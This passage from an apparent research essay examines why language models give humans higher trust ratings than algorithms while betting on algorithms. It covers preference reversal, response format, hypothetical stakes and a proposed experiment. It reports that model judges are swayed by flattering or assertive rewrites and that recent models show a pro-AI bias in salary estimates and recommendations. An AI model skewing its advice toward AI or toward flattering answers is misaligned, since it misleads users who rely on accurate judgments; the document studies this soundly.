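If acceptability drives the ratings, the gap should be widest where preferring a machine would sound callous. In the early version of the study, GPT-4's widest gap was for hiring and firing employees, but GPT-3.5's was for playing the piano, which is not a sensitive subject. People also distrust algorithms for hiring, so the GPT-4 result could instead reflect attitudes in human writing.

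It is also unclear which answer the training would favour. The process that teaches models to be modest about AI can also teach them to be enthusiastic about it, because people often like answers that sound ambitious. The newer models were trained this way too, and their average preference for humans had almost disappeared. Since this explanation can account for either result, it needs independent evidence of what the human judges rewarded.

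Researchers could use the Llama models to test whether the training that follows pretraining causes the gap in stated trust between humans and algorithms. Meta published Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both in the "Instruct" versions that Bo and colleagues tested and in base versions without this later training. A base model only continues text, so researchers would have to rewrite the trust question, perhaps as a half-completed survey form. If the base version's answers showed the same gap, the later training couldn't be its source.

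### Rating and choosing as different kinds of response

People's preferences can reverse when only the form of the answer changes. Suppose that one lottery gives an 8/9 chance of winning 4 dollars and another a 1/9 chance of winning 40 dollars. The average winnings are

8/9 × 4 = 3.56 dollars

1/9 × 40 = 4.44 dollars

Suppose one lottery offers a better chance of winning and another offers a larger prize. Many people choose the first when they can play only one, but they often set a higher selling price for the second. Psychologists call this preference reversal, and *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses an example from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

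The equivalent for language models would be that ratings depend mostly on an agent's reputation and choices depend mostly on something else. The ratings and bets would then diverge even if both prompts contained the same information.

Models' answers clearly do depend on the kind of response. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four Llama and Qwen models judge written answers, either by scoring each one separately from 1 to 7 or by choosing the better of two. They then rewrote the answer that a model had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering:

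| | Scoring separately | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that flipped after the rewrite | About 9% | About 35% |
| Ties between answers of equal quality | 85% to 93% | 2% to 7% |

The ties come from a separate set of answers that all followed their instructions equally well. The models could declare a tie but seldom did, and an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone was enough to decide their choice. The word "algorithm" could likewise decide a forced choice while barely changing a rating.

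Other studies report similar effects. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found that a feature of the options could influence a model's choice when they asked for its preference one way but not when they asked another way. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values models expressed in short and long answers. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, replacing open answers with multiple choice significantly changed the results of all four models in about half of the economic games.

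The number of questions in a prompt can also affect a model's answers. In that paper, asking for 25 investment decisions at once instead of one at a time made Llama-3.1-8B and a small Qwen model less consistent, but not GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) warns that rating a whole list in one pass may by itself cause a model to spread its ratings across the scale. The trust ratings came from a list of 27 tasks, so some of the variation in the trust gaps may come from the list format.

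None of this explains the direction of the divergence. We would expect from Tripathi's result that the ratings would be close to a tie and the bets would lean one way. The 2024 ratings were far from a tie, and the bets leaned the opposite way from the ratings. The comparison with separate scoring is also imperfect, because the trust question already places the human and the algorithm side by side.

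*Motivation in Large Language Models* found that models' motivation ratings predicted which tasks they chose. One of its five models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also in the betting test. If models generally rated one way and chose another, that link would have been weaker. If the difference between rating and choosing helps explain the divergence, it must do so in combination with something specific to humans and algorithms.

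### Imaginary money

The 100 dollar stake is unlikely to explain the divergence, even though only the betting prompt has one. The stake is the same for both agents, and the bet can only be won or lost, so even a very cautious or very reckless bettor should back the agent more likely to be right.

The stake could still change how carefully a model works, but Belotti and colleagues found no detectable change in accuracy from promised payments or from instructions to behave like a human participant. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, removing the payment lowered GPT-4o's consistency score in the risk task by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

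Imaginary money influences choices when it favours one option. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, a promised reward of 1,000 dollars for one of two tasks made models substantially more likely to pick that task. It also raised their reported motivation but didn't consistently improve their work. The stake in the betting test doesn't favour either agent in this way.

The size of a hypothetical stake can also affect how models respond to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues varied a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million. At the highest stakes, the gamble paid $5 million or $15 million with equal probability. A model indifferent to risk would need at least $10 million for certain to give up that gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about $8.5 million, a 15% discount, compared with 5% at the lowest stakes. Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6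 Sol's from zero to 8%. Llama 4 Maverick and a small Qwen model valued the gamble within 4% of its average payoff at every stake.

That growing caution resembles how people respond to large sums, but other results look nothing like human behaviour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* notes that higher stakes usually shift people's behaviour modestly, in a consistent direction, and only when the sums are large relative to income. The models' reactions were much larger and less uniform, and much of the change happened at stakes too small for a person to notice the difference.

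An imaginary stake can therefore matter. Repeating the betting test with no money, 1 dollar and 1 million dollars would be an easy way to check whether it does here. If the 2024 models preferred the algorithm equally often each time, that would rule out the stake as an explanation.

### Why the ratings had changed by January 2026

The newer models differed from the older ones in both tests, and the two changes may have different causes. Bo and colleagues suggest that the newer models both reason better and were trained on text more favourable to AI, but say their study can't identify the cause.

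Better reasoning is a convincing explanation for the bets, which have a correct answer that a model can work out. It is less convincing for the ratings, because the trust question requires no calculation. Reasoning could still affect the ratings indirectly, for example if a model reasons about what kind of algorithm a hospital would use. This could be tested by varying GPT-5's reasoning effort. If it rated algorithms just as highly at the minimum setting, better reasoning would be an unlikely cause of the high ratings.

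As evidence of changing attitudes, Bo and colleagues cite Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng's team asked about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the phrase "AI is like", and collected nearly 12,000 usable metaphors over 12 months of surveys. They used language-processing software to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem:

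| Quality | Change over the period |
|---|---|
| Warmth | +41% |
| Human-likeness | +34% |
| Competence | −8% |

Comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and those with computers and search engines rarer. The timing fits this explanation, because models released by mid-2024 could have learned from only part of this period's writing, and those released in 2025 from all of it.

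The content fits less well. A warmer image of AI may help a chatbot more than it helps a program that diagnoses heart disease. Competence matters most for a diagnosis, and perceived competence declined. Cheng and colleagues found that warmth and competence both predicted how much people trusted AI, so the two trends should have opposite effects on trust. The survey also measured what people said when asked, and we don't know how closely the text in training data matched their answers.

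In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) give more direct evidence that current models favour AI. They had 11 models estimate salaries from a job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. Using 495 matched pairs of real jobs, they swapped an AI-related title with an ordinary one and kept everything else the same. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.17% (95% confidence interval 8.99 to 11.35).

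Some of that increase is justified, because the AI jobs in these pairs really did pay 2.66% more. Dividing one by the other gives the excess:

1.1017 ÷ 1.0266 = 1.073

The models exaggerated the value of an AI title by about 7%. In a separate comparison with recorded salaries, all 11 overestimated pay for AI jobs more than for similar jobs outside AI. The models also recommended AI in about three quarters of their lists of top investments, subjects to study, careers and business ideas, and usually put it first.

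Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that enthusiastic writing about AI, training that rewards agreeable answers, and instructions that cast the model as an AI assistant could all contribute to the divergence. The enthusiasm could also reinforce itself as more machine-written text enters the training data.

This makes it more plausible that favourable text lifted the newer models' ratings of algorithms. But someone could expect AI engineers to earn high salaries and still doubt that algorithms are reliable. The study also has no comparable results for mid-2024 models, so it can't show that the bias grew. One of its 11 models, Llama 3.3 70B, dates from late 2024 and showed the same bias as the rest.

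Higher ratings may also partly reflect real progress, since algorithms became much more capable between the two tests. The effect of this progress would be difficult to separate from that of favourable text, because much of the text describes the progress.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The most useful next experiment would vary both the kind of response and the information that models receive. Each model would rate the agents in some prompts and bet on them in others, both with and without track records. Every prompt would cover one task and describe the agents in the same words. Ratings and bets would have the same neutral option, because offering one can change the results.

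The experiment would show each unequal set of records twice, swapping which column of predictions is labelled as the algorithm's and which as the cardiologist's. Any difference between a model's two answers would then come from the labels. Some prompts would contain equal records, such as seven correct predictions out of ten for each agent, so that only the labels could favour either one.

The invented numbers below show how often a model might favour the algorithm under four patterns. In ratings, favouring the algorithm means giving it the higher score.

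| Pattern | Response | No records | Equal records | Algorithm better | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information decides | Rating | 20% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| | Bet | 20% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Misread records | Rating | 20% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| | Bet | 20% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Response decides | Rating | 20% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| | Bet | 75% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Only ratings are skewed | Rating | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2% |
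| | Bet | 50% | 50% | 95% | 5% |

If the model's choices depend on the information it has, its ratings and bets will agree in every column. Both will favor the expert until the model is shown a better record for the algorithm, and if the records are equal, both will favor the expert because of the expert's reputation. This result would support the explanation that the model was asked different things in the two original tests.

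In the second pattern, ratings and bets also agree, but showing the model records moves both towards the algorithm, almost regardless of what the records contain. The model is misreading the records and relying on the label instead. Writing out the totals should then reduce the 70% in the last column to about 5%.

In the third pattern, the model rates the human higher but bets on the algorithm, whatever information it has about them. This would support the explanation that rating differs from choosing, or that the model has a habit of delegating from its training in tool use. Asking which agent was more accurate, instead of which should make the next prediction, would help separate those two causes. Repeating the bets without money would show whether the stake was responsible.

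In the last pattern, the bets are sound and only the ratings favour the human. Training for acceptable answers could produce this pattern, but so could distrust of algorithms absorbed from human writing, if it affected only direct statements. Comparing a base model with its Instruct version would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The study by Bo and colleagues already fills three of the eight cells for each model, namely ratings without records, bets with the algorithm ahead, and bets with the human ahead. For the smaller models of 2024, the regression estimates that about 78% of bets were on the algorithm when it was ahead and about 69% when the human was ahead. A typical model favoured the algorithm in roughly 18% of its ratings. Of the four patterns, only "misread records" and "response decides" fit these figures.

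The two explanations that fit the results make opposite predictions for two conditions that nobody has tested: ratings with records and bets without them. If the 2024 models misread the records, they should favour the algorithm in the ratings and the human in the bets. If their preference depends on whether they are rating or betting, they should favour the human in the ratings and the algorithm in the bets. Researchers could run these two conditions first, on whichever of the 2024 models they can still obtain. The Llama models are the best candidates because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the same version.
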